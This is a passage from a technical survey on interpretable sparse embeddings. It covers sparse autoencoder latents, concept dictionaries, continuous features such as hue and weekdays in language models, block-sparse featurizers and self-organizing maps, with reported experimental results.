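Two collections can be compared by calculating the share of documents in which each latent is active and looking for the largest differences. In a comparison of Grok-4 with nine other leading models, this method showed that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions 20 percentage points more often. The baselines were language models that read pairs of responses and proposed differences. They used two to eight times as many tokens and on average found smaller differences, according to a language model that checked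 every proposal. The method saves the most tokens when there are many collections to compare, because each document is embedded only once.

The same embeddings can reveal unexpected correlations. Jiang and colleagues hid ten artificial texts, including Croatian texts full of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. They found the planted patterns by looking for latents with unrelated labels that were often active together. A language model that read the whole collection found the patterns on some attempts but not others, depending on the order of the texts.

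The method then found a real oddity in the data used to train the model Tulu-3, where mathematical prompts tended to be paired with responses containing "I hope it is correct". Tests on new prompts confirmed that Tulu-3 had learned to add the phrase, even to some answers about programming. The language model baseline did not find the pattern.

The third task was clustering. Dense embeddings grouped solutions to school mathematics problems by subject, such as money or travel time. When the researchers kept only the 500 latents whose labels were closest to "step by step reasoning", the clusters reflected how the solutions were written, for example with "first" and "then" or with "so" and "since". These clusters were less distinct. A language model that saw only the cluster descriptions assigned 55–75% of solutions to the right SAE cluster, compared with 42%, 94% and 98% for the three dense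 clusters. In the fourth task, searching for documents by a property such as tone, SAEs matched or beat the baselines.

SAE embeddings still take more computation than dense ones, and they are not trained to place similar documents close together. Absorption can also skew comparisons between collections. If the "dog" latent does not activate whenever a text names a breed, the comparison will undercount dogs in the collection that names more breeds.

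### Features in satellite embeddings

Satellite data allow a stricter test because independent maps show what was on the ground. Two public products, Tessera and AlphaEarth, compress a year of observations of each ten-metre square into 128 and 64 numbers respectively. Young and Keshav (2026), in *Earth embeddings are decomposable records of the land surface*, trained separate SAEs for different regions. Their SAEs for Tessera had 1,024 latents, of which 16 could be active for any one square.

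No single dimension of Tessera corresponded to the 2021 Dixie Fire in California, but 32 latents became more active on burned land the year after the fire. Their average was higher for a burned square than for an unburned one 91% of the time. Removing these latents' contribution from the embeddings lowered the accuracy of a simple classifier for burned land by 19 percentage points, while removing 32 random latents had almost no effect.

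The results for crops are more modest. In an Iowa tile about 11 km across, one raw dimension already separated crops well, but it was hard to read because the squares with the lowest values were 93% corn and those with the highest were 68% developed land. The SAE's corn latent was active on 40% of the tile, and 91% of those squares were corn. Young and Keshav tested the same corn and soy latents on 100 tiles across the Corn Belt and compared them with the best raw dimensions. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall.

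| Rule | Corn | Soy |
|---|---|---|
| One latent, active or not | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Best raw dimension, tuned for each tile | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Best raw dimension, one fixed rule for all tiles | 0.90 | 0.87 |

The latents beat the fixed rule on 71 tiles for corn and 98 for soy, but a raw dimension tuned to each tile did about as well as the latents. For crops, the SAE therefore mainly provides a rule that works in new places without adjustment. This is useful for anyone without a crop map to tune against, but the information was already easy to get from the dense embedding.

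In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) trained SAEs on embeddings from the whole world and got less encouraging results. They sorted the classes on existing maps into 20 groups, such as water and cropland, and counted how many groups each raw dimension and each SAE latent could detect. The median raw dimension of AlphaEarth detected 12. Of the latents in a Matryoshka SAE, 8% detected exactly one group and 80% detected none. They also picked the most specific latent and the most specific raw dimension for each group. These latents detected only their own group, while the raw dimensions detected a median of eight. However, the raw dimensions were better at detecting the group they were picked for, with an average score of 0.84 against 0.75 (0.5 is chance).

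Part of the difference comes from the test, which usually counts a latent as detecting a group only if it is active on at least 30% of the group's area. The average latent is active on only 1.6% of all land, so a latent for rice paddies in one country could be readable and still fail to detect "cropland". For the same reason, an SAE with a random dictionary looked just as specialised as trained SAEs, but it was much worse at rebuilding the embeddings, leaving 22% of the variance unexplained compared with 2.7%.

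### A dictionary of words chosen in advance

An SAE learns its latents during training, so they have to be named afterwards. In *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) start with a dictionary of named concepts instead. It contains the 10,000 most common single words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases in a large set of image captions, after they removed near-duplicates and unsuitable material. CLIP's text encoder gives each entry a direction, and a sparse coding search with non-negative coordinates describes each picture with about 5 to 20 of these directions. SpLiCE needs no training, but CLIP puts pictures and text in different regions of its space. To correct for this, Bhalla and colleagues subtract the average picture embedding from the picture embeddings and the average concept embedding from the concept embeddings.

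*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) contrasts this fixed dictionary with the dictionaries that other methods learn. A fixed dictionary makes it easy to find and change a particular concept. In one experiment, setting the concepts for glasses to zero cut accuracy at detecting glasses in portraits from 88% to 69%, while accuracy for gender fell only from 97% to 96%. SpLiCE also showed that "swimwear" was unusually common among pictures of women in CIFAR100, a standard image collection. A manual check found that at least 70 of these 600 pictures showed women in bikinis or underwear, or partly undressed.

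SpLiCE classifies images almost as accurately as CLIP, but its reconstructed vectors are often no closer to the originals than those built from a random dictionary. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the missing part is mostly meaningless "noise", such as camera angle. Some of it must be meaningful, though, because adding the names of ImageNet's categories to the dictionary raised accuracy on ImageNet considerably. Many of these names are for animals, such as the red-breasted merganser, that one or two common words cannot describe. A fixed vocabulary cannot reveal a concept that nobody thought to include, but an SAE might have a latent for it.

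### Latents that change between runs

Retraining an SAE from different random starting values yields different latents. Young and Keshav trained five SAEs on the area of the Dixie Fire and matched each latent with its closest counterpart in another run. The median cosine similarity was 0.63, an angle of about 51 degrees. A database that labels latent 904 "corn" therefore has to keep the SAE that produced it, because the label probably won't fit latent 904 in a retrained SAE.

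Groups of latents were much more stable than individual latents. The average direction of the fire latents had a cosine similarity of 0.93 to 0.96 between runs, and each run's group gave the correct date for 84–92% of large fires in the western United States. This suggests that the embeddings contain a stable representation of fire, which each SAE divides differently among its latents.

Another response is to trust only latents that recur across SAEs. Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on artificial data made from 512 known features in 256 dimensions. The more closely a latent matched one in a second SAE, the more closely it tended to match a true feature (correlation 0.63). But in some runs, about 15 latents per SAE closely matched latents in the other SAE and resembled no true feature.

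Marks and colleagues trained several SAEs in parallel with a penalty for disagreement, restarting any that had too many inactive latents early on. The SAEs recovered more of the true features, and reconstruction error on activations from GPT-2 Small fell by up to 21%. But because the SAEs were trained to agree, their agreement is no longer independent evidence that a latent is real.

### No single correct size

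An SAE with more latents often divides a concept into narrower ones, which is called splitting. Benson and colleagues picked out three latents for woody vegetation that were most active in tropical rainforest, hot semi-arid and cold northern climates, which suggests that an SAE could discover subtypes without labels. However, when they divided forests at random into compact regions of the same size, the regions matched the climate maps about as well, so the latents may just represent different parts of the world.

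If an SAE were finding a fixed set of features, the number of active latents should level off as the dictionary grows. Shi and colleagues describe a comparison in which this number kept rising with dictionary size for transcoders, close relatives of SAEs that predict a layer's output instead of rebuilding its input. The number of components used by a method that decomposes the network's weights did level off, at about 6,500 to 7,000, even when eight times as many were available as in the smallest run. But weight components describe what a network does and do not directly provide a sparse embedding of an item.

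In a standard set of SAE tests, absorption also got worse with size for every type except Matryoshka. SPINE's topics were more coherent with 2,000 dimensions than with 500, but its performance on language tasks dropped severely with 2,000.

An embedding can be useful without being the only correct one. An archive of pet photographs may need only "dog", while a breeder needs "husky". Matryoshka SAEs partly serve both, since their early latents form a smaller dictionary within the larger one. But researchers choose the sizes of the nested dictionaries, so the levels need not match levels in the data.

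### Tasks on which simpler methods win

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that simple classifiers on a model's dense activations detected harmful requests better than classifiers on SAE latents, and gave SAE research a lower priority. Shi and colleagues describe a similar result for a grammatical task in which GPT-2 Small must identify which of two people receives something. Researchers built a dictionary by hand from the averages of labelled examples. SAEs trained on sentences from the task performed nearly as well as this dictionary, but SAEs trained on ordinary text did worse in every test. The researchers also spent less effort tuning the SAEs trained on ordinary text, which may explain some of the gap.

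Kendiukhov (2026), in *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model*, asked whether an SAE could help control a model. The astronomy model AION-1 receives an image of a galaxy and a map of where the survey's software detected objects. Shifting the map by 25 pixels without changing the image cut the model's estimate of the galaxy's brightness by 79%. Kendiukhov tried to reverse this by adding a direction to the model's internal vectors. The simplest direction was the difference between the average vector with a correct map and the average with a shifted one. Another came from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the vectors vary most. For the SAEs, he combined the latents that responded most to a correct map.

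| Direction added | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Random | 13.4% |
| From 15 SAEs | 26.0–74.7% (median 52.2%) |
| Difference between averages | 64.3% |
| PCA | 68.1–73.4% |

Only two of the 15 SAEs beat the difference between averages, which takes a single subtraction. Changing only the random starting values moved the result by as much as 18.4 percentage points, so a study that trains one SAE could easily reach the wrong conclusion about the method. Reconstruction error was also a poor guide to how much of the loss an SAE would recover. The SAE that rebuilt the vectors best recovered 53.5%, while the one that recovered most had nearly three times as much unexplained variance and only about a tenth of its latents alive. The experiment covers one behaviour of one model, but it gives a practical reason to train several SAEs and test each on the intended use.

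This may be because squared error gives most weight to the directions that vary most, whether or not the model uses them. In one case that Shi and colleagues describe, an ordinary SAE devoted 593 latents to a direction that barely affected the model's output, while an SAE trained partly to preserve that output used two. When SAEs are trained only to preserve the output, their latents again differ from run to run.

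Defenders of SAEs can reply that these comparisons start with a known target. Someone with labelled examples of harmful requests or shifted maps can train a classifier or subtract one average from another, and has little need for an SAE. Nobody could have done that for "I hope it is correct" in Tulu-3's training data before knowing the phrase was there. Jiang and colleagues used the SAE to suggest where to look, then confirmed the pattern by reading the examples and testing the model on new prompts, so their conclusion did not depend on the latents having accurate names.

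## Concepts that vary continuously

Giving each concept its own dimension works well for things that are either present or absent, such as a dog in a photograph, but less well for concepts with a range of values. One example is hue, which can be arranged on a colour wheel in eight steps of 45 degrees: red at 0°, then orange, yellow, green, turquoise, blue, purple and pink.

A dense embedding can represent any hue exactly with two coordinates, cos θ and sin θ, where θ is the hue's angle on the color wheel. Red is (1, 0), orange is (0.71, 0.71) and yellow is (0, 1). But neither coordinate has a natural name. The cosine is 0.71 for both orange and pink, and 0 for both yellow and purple. Measuring θ from a different hue would give two other coordinates that work equally well.

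A sparse embedding could instead have eight dimensions, one for each 45-degree arc, with a 1 for the arc that contains the hue. Anyone can name these dimensions, but the similarities between hues are now wrong.

| Pair of hues | Cosine similarity, two dense coordinates | Cosine similarity, eight sparse dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Orange and yellow | 0.71 | 0 |
| Orange and turquoise | −0.71 | 0 |
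| 67° and 68°, on either side of an edge | 1.00 | 0 |
| 23° and 67°, both in the orange arc | 0.72 | 1 |

Overlapping arcs make the change from one colour to the next gradual. If each dimension fades from 1 at the centre of its arc to 0 at the centre of the next, a hue at 60° gets 0.67 for "orange" and 0.33 for "yellow". Neighbouring dimensions are then sometimes active together, so a program could work out the order of the wheel from enough examples. The list of names still doesn't show that order, and pure orange and pure yellow still share no active dimension.

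### Circles and curves in language models

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) provided the best-known early evidence that language models hold such structures. They grouped sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents with similar dictionary directions, rebuilt a model's activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in calendar order. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months.

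By their definition, a circle is a single feature because no rotation splits it into parts that vary independently or never occur together. On the colour wheel, the cosine and sine of a hue's angle are not independent, since a cosine of 1 forces the sine to be 0. Latitude and longitude, by contrast, can count as two features.

Engels and colleagues also tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months. They then moved the activation for one day to another day's place on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 correctly answered only 8 of the 49 questions about days, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it.

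The overlapping arcs have a close counterpart in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how the model determines when to start a new line in fixed-width text, which requires tracking the number of characters in the current line. They found ten latents that each respond to a range of counts, such as 35–55 or 45–65, with about two active at a time. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions contain 95% of their variance. Moving an activation along this curve changed where the model broke the line.

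Gurnee and colleagues treat the ten latents and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing, but they note that splitting the curve into latents imposes a "complexity tax" on the reader. This burden is small here because the labels are numbers, which are easy to put in order. Labels such as "orange" and "turquoise" are harder to order for anyone who doesn't know the colour wheel.

### Whether anything lies between the points

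A model may arrange concepts in a circle without representing anything between them. Engels and colleagues noticed that the days of the week cluster at the corners of a heptagon, though adding "very early" or "very late" moved a day towards its neighbour. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested whether clock times have this effect in Llama-3.1-8B. They moved a day by at most 6.3° around the ring, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far.

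They also pushed the activation for one day halfway towards the next day's activation and asked the model when a train would leave. The predicted departure time changed by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size in a direction off the ring changed it by one to two hours. The days therefore behave like seven separate states in a circle, and seven named dimensions would describe them well if something also recorded their order.

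Hue, which Gupta and colleagues did not test, may be different because there are real colours between orange and yellow. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B about 900 colour codes and found the activations on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around it and lightness as another dimension. Moving an activation along the surface changed the predicted colour names smoothly. But they intervened at layer 19 of 32, and Gupta and colleagues found that even the weekdays change smoothly when the intervention is late in the network. Smooth output is therefore only weak evidence of a continuous representation.

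Other work suggests that models learn an order of colours, but not exactly the one people see. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that models trained only on text arrange colours compactly and in partly similar ways across languages. This arrangement only weakly matches CIE-LAB, a standard map of perceived colour differences. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (Savietto, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) reports that models that also process images have similar vectors for nearby hues. When two vectors overlapped more, the models tended to make more errors or be less confident in tasks such as finding one object among others.

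### Latents that crowd onto a curve

A curve can also use up latents that an SAE needs for other things. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points from a circle and found that the loss kept falling until there were dozens of latents. The sparsity penalty helps explain this, because each extra latent slightly lowers the average penalty. A point that lies exactly on a latent's direction can be rebuilt with a value of 1. Rebuilding a point midway between two directions exactly takes two values that add up to 1.41 with four evenly spaced latents, 1.08 with eight and 1.01 with 24.

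Michaud and colleagues treat training as the division of a budget. An SAE with N latents gives nᵢ of them to feature i so as to minimise

Σ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ)

where pᵢ is how often the feature occurs and Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss that remains on it. A feature that is simply present or absent needs one latent, so if all features were like this, the SAE would learn the N most common ones. On a curve, the loss may fall slowly, in proportion to n^(−β).

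Suppose all features are curves of this kind, and the frequency of the i-th most common one is proportional to i^(−(1+α)). If β is larger than α, the number of features the SAE finds grows in proportion to N, the number of latents. If β is smaller, the number grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, for example, an SAE with 1,000 times as many latents finds about 160 times as many features.

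Even a single feature that varies along a curve can take up many of an SAE's latents. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a curve, an SAE with 100 million latents found just 3 million features. A concept as common as colour could similarly take latents that would otherwise have represented rarer concepts, such as the red-breasted merganser.

Michaud and colleagues could not establish whether real SAEs have this problem, since nobody knows α or β for a real network. Encouragingly, they found that extra latents soon stopped helping when the points varied in their distance from the centre as well as their angle. Real circles may also vary in both ways, because Engels and colleagues found that the days of the week form something closer to a cone, whose radius grows with the strength of the activation.

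### Shattering, compact capture and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a curved shape, which researchers call a manifold.

| Regime | On the colour wheel | For the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Shattering | Each small range of hues has its own latent, and different ranges share almost none | Clear names, but no sign that they belong together |
| Compact capture | The same few latents are active for every hue, and their values show which hue it is | Few latents to read, but no names for them |
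| Dilution | Several latents with overlapping ranges are active for each hue, out of a large and partly redundant set | Names that are partly right and partly repeat one another |

Compact capture requires a fixed set of latents to closely reconstruct every point on a shape, using no more latents than the flat space containing the shape has dimensions. A circle lies in a plane, so two latents should be enough. (If latents cannot be negative, the SAE needs at least a third direction or a shifted centre to reach the whole circle.) Bhalla and colleagues treat compact capture as the ideal. It describes the shape with the fewest latents, but those latents are again the cosine and sine, which nobody can label as concepts. For someone who wants labelled dimensions, shattering with a record of the order would be more useful.

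They first produced all three regimes with artificial data. Each item was the sum of points from four of 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips. They trained SAEs with 512 latents, of which 3 to 25 were active per item. Compact capture was best at about four active latents, and larger numbers led to dilution.

SAEs trained on Llama-3.1-8B were in the dilution regime. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and examined concepts such as colour, temperature, age and the days of the week. For each concept, they picked the most useful latents one at a time and measured how well the chosen latents reconstructed the concept's shape. The fit kept improving well past the number of latents that compact capture would need. When the concept was the year, some latents responded to the last digit, and so became active every ten years, while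 others responded to the decade. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plain-language account of the work, gives a temperature example in which a latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" is active at one end of the range and one labelled "Extreme heat and its effects on activities and environments" is active at the other.

Dilution may help explain why retrained SAEs have different latents. Bhalla and colleagues found that the directions of individual latents matched poorly between SAEs, but that different SAEs represented positions on a given shape in very similar ways. Similarly, the fire latents in satellite embeddings were much more stable as a group than individually. Curves are unlikely to be the only cause, however, because Marks and colleagues' SAEs also disagreed on artificial data made from single directions.

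The other problem is that changing one latent often fails to steer a model as intended. On the colour wheel, doubling the "orange" latent moves the point from (0.71, 0.71) to (1.41, 1.41), which is off the wheel and no closer to yellow.

### Regrouping the latents afterwards

If a shape is split across many latents, a program can search for the ones that belong together. Engels and colleagues grouped latents that point in similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues argue that this can fail because the latents in a compact capture may be nearly perpendicular, and those in a shattered shape may also point in quite different directions.

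They look instead at which latents are active at the same time. For each activation, they set sᵢ to 1 if latent i is active and to −1 if it is not, then fit the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

The first sum runs over all pairs of latents. hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active, and Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between latents i and j, given the states of all the others. If "yellow" and "ripe" are often active together only because both accompany "banana", the J between them should be close to zero.

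Compact capture produces positive links because the latents are active together, while shattering produces negative links because each latent excludes the others. The method therefore groups latents by the size of J, ignoring its sign, and keeps a group if its values form a low-dimensional shape.

Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of association on nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperature. The Ising links and a simpler measure, the probability that one latent is active given that another is, separated the three concepts most clearly, but similarity of directions did not. When they applied the Ising method to a whole SAE without labels, they found groups for temperature, colour and political bias, as well as an unexpected group that tracks measurement error and uncertainty in scientific text.

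The test used only nine latents, and dilution is the hardest case for the method because it mixes positive and negative links within one group. The researchers call regrouping a workaround. Finding a group also doesn't reveal the order within it. On a perfectly shattered color wheel, "orange" excludes "turquoise" just as it excludes "yellow", so the order has to come from the dictionary directions. The researchers recovered the shapes best by projecting activations onto the space that a group's directions span.

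### Dimensions that switch on together

Another approach builds the groups into training. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) proposes block-sparse featurizers, which divide the dimensions into small blocks and choose whole blocks instead of single latents. For each item, the featurizer treats each block's values as a vector, keeps the k longest vectors and sets the rest to zero. Values within an active block can be positive or negative.

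A two-dimensional block could represent the colour wheel. The values (0.6, 0.6) have a length of 0.85, which shows how strongly colour is present, and an angle of 45°, which means orange. A person can name the block "colour" but not its two coordinates, because their axes are as arbitrary as those of a dense embedding. The method confines this problem to a few dimensions at a time. To read a block, Fel and colleagues find its main directions of variation and display them as colours over the image.

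On artificial mixtures of known shapes, single blocks recovered 93–97% of a shape's variance, compared with about 53% for single latents in a TopK SAE. On DINOv3, an image model, blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest description of the activations at a fixed accuracy. Much of the saving comes from having fewer active units to identify. Specifying which 10 of 1,000 blocks are active takes 78 bits, while specifying which 30 of 3,000 latents are active takes 239. Even when Fel and colleagues allowed 16 dimensions per block, the average block used about three.

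In InceptionV1, where earlier researchers had found separate neurons and SAE latents for curves at different angles, a single block covered all the angles. In DINOv3, one block tracked how much sunlight fell on any of twelve computer-generated objects as the sun moved. In the image generator SDXL, a fitted grid that keeps neighbours together inside a block was used to vary a hat or a cup of coffee step by step.

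An independent test in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) was less favourable. It used 128 artificial features, half of them straight lines and half curved shapes. When some features tended to occur together, blocks recovered an average of 0.77 of the variance, while single SAE latents recovered 0.36. Grouping the latents after training raised the SAE's average to 0.59, which closed more than half of the gap without a new architecture.

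Some shapes were still split between two blocks. Jerpelea and Ananthram reduced this by making blocks with similar directions compete for each item, which raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 77% to 90%. But blocks can also merge separate features, and some held three unrelated straight-line features. In DINOv3 and CLIP, most features were spread over several blocks.

Related proposals are appearing quickly. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) adds a penalty on the number of dimensions a block uses, and *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) uses objects in pictures to guide what each group learns. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) reports blocks for a robot's own position and its progress through a task. There is less evidence for text. Fel and colleagues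 suspect that blocks would be a poor match for language if applied directly, because language may have a different structure.

### Why neighbours are worth recording

Single latents remain useful. "Extreme heat" accurately names one end of the temperature range, and a person can search with it. But a zero is easy to misread. A zero for "dog" usually means that there is no dog, apart from errors such as absorption, whereas a zero for "orange" may mean that the item is grey or only that its orange is slightly yellower than the latent's range.

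Comparisons between collections have the same weakness. If one set of photographs is a little yellower than another, the "orange" latent may fall sharply and the "yellow" latent rise. Someone who reads the latents one by one would report two large changes instead of one small shift.

How often this matters depends on how many concepts vary continuously. In image models, the average block has three dimensions, which suggests that many do. In language models, researchers have mostly studied concepts they chose because they expected a curve. Engels and colleagues were unsure why their search had not found more.

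Recording which dimensions are neighbours would fix much of the problem with little extra data. The colour wheel needs only eight pairs, from red–orange to pink–red. A search program could then give partial credit when two items activate adjacent dimensions, and a reader could see that "orange" and "yellow" had moved together. A table of pairs would be enough for a program, while a grid would let a person see the neighbours at a glance. Neither would show whether anything lies between two neighbours, since Monday and Tuesday would also be recorded as neighbours even though no day falls between them.

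## Placing the dimensions on a map

An embedding is spatially ordered if every dimension has a fixed cell on a grid and dimensions in neighbouring cells stand for similar things. Similar dimensions don't all have to be neighbours, and a flat grid rarely has room to place them all next to each other.

Spatial order concerns how an embedding's dimensions are arranged, which is separate from how close items are in the original space. In any useful dense embedding, the vectors for "cat" and "dog" have a high cosine, whatever order their coordinates are in. Spatial order also differs from a two-dimensional plot of items, which reduces each item to one point. Such a plot would have to place "jaguar" near the cats, near the cars or somewhere between. A spatially ordered embedding represents "jaguar" as a pattern of active cells, which can include cells in both regions.

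The lecture slides *Slide07 Supplemental* (Choe, 2012) show two pictures of a grid trained on sixteen animals. One marks each animal at the cell that matches it best, giving a plot of sixteen points. The other labels every cell with the animal it responds to most strongly, and the labels divide the whole grid into coherent categories. Such maps are older than word embeddings. Ritter and Kohonen (1989), in *Self-Organizing Semantic Maps*, arranged words using the contexts in which each one appears.

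Dense embeddings can have spatial order too. In *Conceptual Shadows*, Spillner, Porzel and colleagues (2023) took the 300-dimensional GloVe vectors of 10,000 English words and represented each dimension by its values across those words. They then used a self-organizing map (SOM) to assign each dimension its own pixel in a 15 × 20 image. They wanted a meaningful layout because people see meaning in which pixels of an image are close together, and the usual order of the dimensions has none.

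One pair of neighbouring pixels reflected how formal a word is. Dimension 105 was strongly negative for words such as "deleterious", and dimension 140 for swear words and "lol". Swapping the two values in the vector for "elucidate" produced a vector whose nearest word was "explain". But the other dimensions that the researchers picked at random had no recognisable theme, and the layout couldn't give them one. Most dimensions also differed so little from one another that their places on the map were probably arbitrary.

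### Semantic folding

De Sousa Webber starts from text, so every dimension has a readable meaning before it has a position. The method has three steps:

1. Cut a collection of documents, such as the English Wikipedia, into snippets.
2. Place the snippets on a 128 × 128 grid so that those with many words in common are close together. A cell can hold several snippets.
3. For each word, write a 1 in every cell whose snippets contain it and a 0 in all the others.

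The result is a "semantic fingerprint" of 16,384 bits. A person can find out what a bit means by reading the snippets in its cell. Snippet length affects which words are treated as similar. With snippets of one to three sentences, "Socrates" is closest to names such as "Plato" and "Archimedes", while longer snippets link it to "philosophy" and "truth".

De Sousa Webber prints the whole fingerprint of "apple", which has 328 active bits. That is 2% of 16,384, rounded to the nearest bit, so the published system probably limits every word to 2% of the bits instead of marking every cell where the word occurs.

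The fingerprint for "apple" covers several senses of the word, which can be separated by turning off bits. "Computer" overlaps most with "apple". Turning off the bits they share makes "fruit" the closest word, and turning off the fruit bits as well makes it "records", because of the Beatles' label.

To make a fingerprint for a longer text, the method counts how many of its words' fingerprints cover each cell and keeps only the cells with the highest counts. This also helps with ambiguous words. In an article about computers, many words share the computing cells of "apple" but few share its fruit cells, so the fruit cells drop out.

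De Sousa Webber uses two dimensions mainly because the neocortex is a sheet and receives two-dimensional signals from the skin and the retina. This isn't evidence that the topics of Wikipedia fit on a flat surface, though it might matter to someone who wants to feed fingerprints into a model of the cortex.

### Rasa's open version

Rasa, a chatbot software company, published a variant with a fully described training procedure. According to the second part of its *Exploring Semantic Map Embeddings*, each snippet becomes a long binary vector with one position per vocabulary word, and a SOM arranges these vectors on the grid. Every cell starts with a random vector. The algorithm finds the best-matching cell for each snippet, then replaces every cell's vector with a weighted average of the snippet vectors, giving more weight to snippets whose best match is nearby on the grid. It repeats these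 steps while shrinking the radius within which cells count as nearby.

After training, the entry for "apple" in a cell's vector is roughly the probability that a snippet belonging to that cell contains "apple". Rasa reads this entry from every cell, by default adjusts it for how frequent words are overall in that cell, and switches on the 2% of cells with the highest values. A 128 × 128 map of Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 79,649 words took a day or two to train.

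Rasa's *Exploring Semantic Map Embeddings / Part I* (2021) also describes a way to merge words into a text. Simple stacking works badly for very short texts. If two words have 328 active cells each and share 60, the shared cells get a count of 2, and the other 536 tie at 1 for the remaining 268 places. Rasa breaks such ties by first giving extra weight to active cells that have active neighbours. A cell in the middle of a cluster is then chosen over an isolated one, on the assumption that clusters represent a word's main meanings.

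To test the embeddings, Rasa measured the overlap between paired words from BLESS, a dataset that labels how two words are related. "Alligator", for example, is paired with "frog" (another animal), "leg" (a part), "green" (an attribute) and "electronic" (unrelated). Related pairs tended to overlap more, especially those in the same category, but many pairs labelled unrelated also had high overlap.

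| Pair labelled "unrelated" | Overlap | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| saxophone, lead | 56.1% | Both occur in lists of musicians |
| guitar, arrangement | 49.4% | Both are musical terms |
| robin, curling | 33.8% | Robin Welsh was a curler |
| butterfly, found | 21.6% | Encyclopedias state where a species is found |
| oven, liquid | 18.9% | Both occur in texts about polymer clay |

Rasa argues that many of these pairs are related, and for the musical ones this is fair. But "robin" and "curling" are related only because an encyclopedia mentions them together. Overlap on this map therefore measures shared contexts more than shared meaning, and a search for one word may return things that merely appear in the same articles. Rasa gives no scores for other embeddings on this test, so it doesn't show whether dense vectors would do better.

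### Fitting a map to dense embeddings

Pedersen applies a SOM to existing dense embeddings instead of text. Each cell c has a reference vector w_c with as many numbers as the embeddings, 768 for instance. Berthier, Shokry and colleagues (2025), in *torchsom*, which presents a software library of that name, give the standard training rule. For an embedding x, the winner b is the cell with the closest reference vector:

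b = argmin_c ‖x − w_c‖

Every cell then moves towards x, and cells near the winner move most:

w_c ← w_c + α h_c (x − w_c), where h_c = exp(−d_c² / 2σ²)

Here α is the learning rate, σ is the width of the neighbourhood, and d_c is the distance on the grid between cell c and the winner. With α = 0.5 and σ = 1, the winner moves 50% of the way to x, a cell next to it 30%, a cell two steps away 7% and a cell three steps away less than 1%. Both α and σ start large to give the map a rough overall order, then shrink during training so that individual cells can adjust to details.

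The rule uses two distances. The winner depends on the distance between vectors, and h_c depends on the distance between cells on the grid. Spatial order arises because each update moves nearby cells towards the same input, so their reference vectors become similar.

An ordinary SOM describes an item by its winner alone. Pedersen activates the K cells with the closest reference vectors, which gives a sparse distributed representation (SDR) with exactly K active bits. If the map is well ordered, the other active cells are usually next to the winner, so a typical item activates a compact patch.

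### A blend or two parts

Pedersen's recipe uses a self-organising map (SOM), which compares an item's whole vector with each cell, whereas non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) rebuild the vector by adding parts. The methods therefore treat an item that contains several things differently.

The photograph of a cat in a car from the earlier example has the embedding (0.8, 0.6), where "cat" is (1, 0) and "car" is (0, 1). An additive code can describe it exactly as 0.8 "cat" plus 0.6 "car". A SOM instead places the photograph at the unit whose vector is closest to its embedding.

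| Reference vector | Distance from the photograph |
|---|---|
| "cat", (1, 0) | 0.63 |
| "car", (0, 1) | 0.89 |
| A cell between them, (0.5, 0.5) | 0.32 |

Cells like the third one are common on a trained map. Where two regions meet, the updates pull the border cells toward both, so their vectors end up in between. In Rasa's demonstration with colours, for example, interpolated shades connect the clusters. If the cat and car regions touch, the photograph may therefore activate a patch on the border that represents neither a cat nor a car.

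If the regions are far apart, there may be no such border. Even then, the cat cells are closer than the car cells, so if there are at least K cat cells, they fill all K places, leaving none for the car cells. Each concept gets its own cluster only if the distances are almost equal or K is larger than the number of cells in the nearer region.

A third possibility is that no cell fits well. The K closest cells are then only slightly closer than the rest and may lie anywhere on the map. Pedersen's pattern for a cat driving a car is more spread out than a single-concept pattern is supposed to be, but one picture can't show whether the input matched two concepts or none. The same ambiguity makes scattered activity harder to interpret as a warning sign.

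Pedersen suggests combining SDRs by taking the union of their active cells. It would help to do this with the average cat and car patterns, then count how many of the photograph's active cells fall inside the union and how many of those belong to each pattern.

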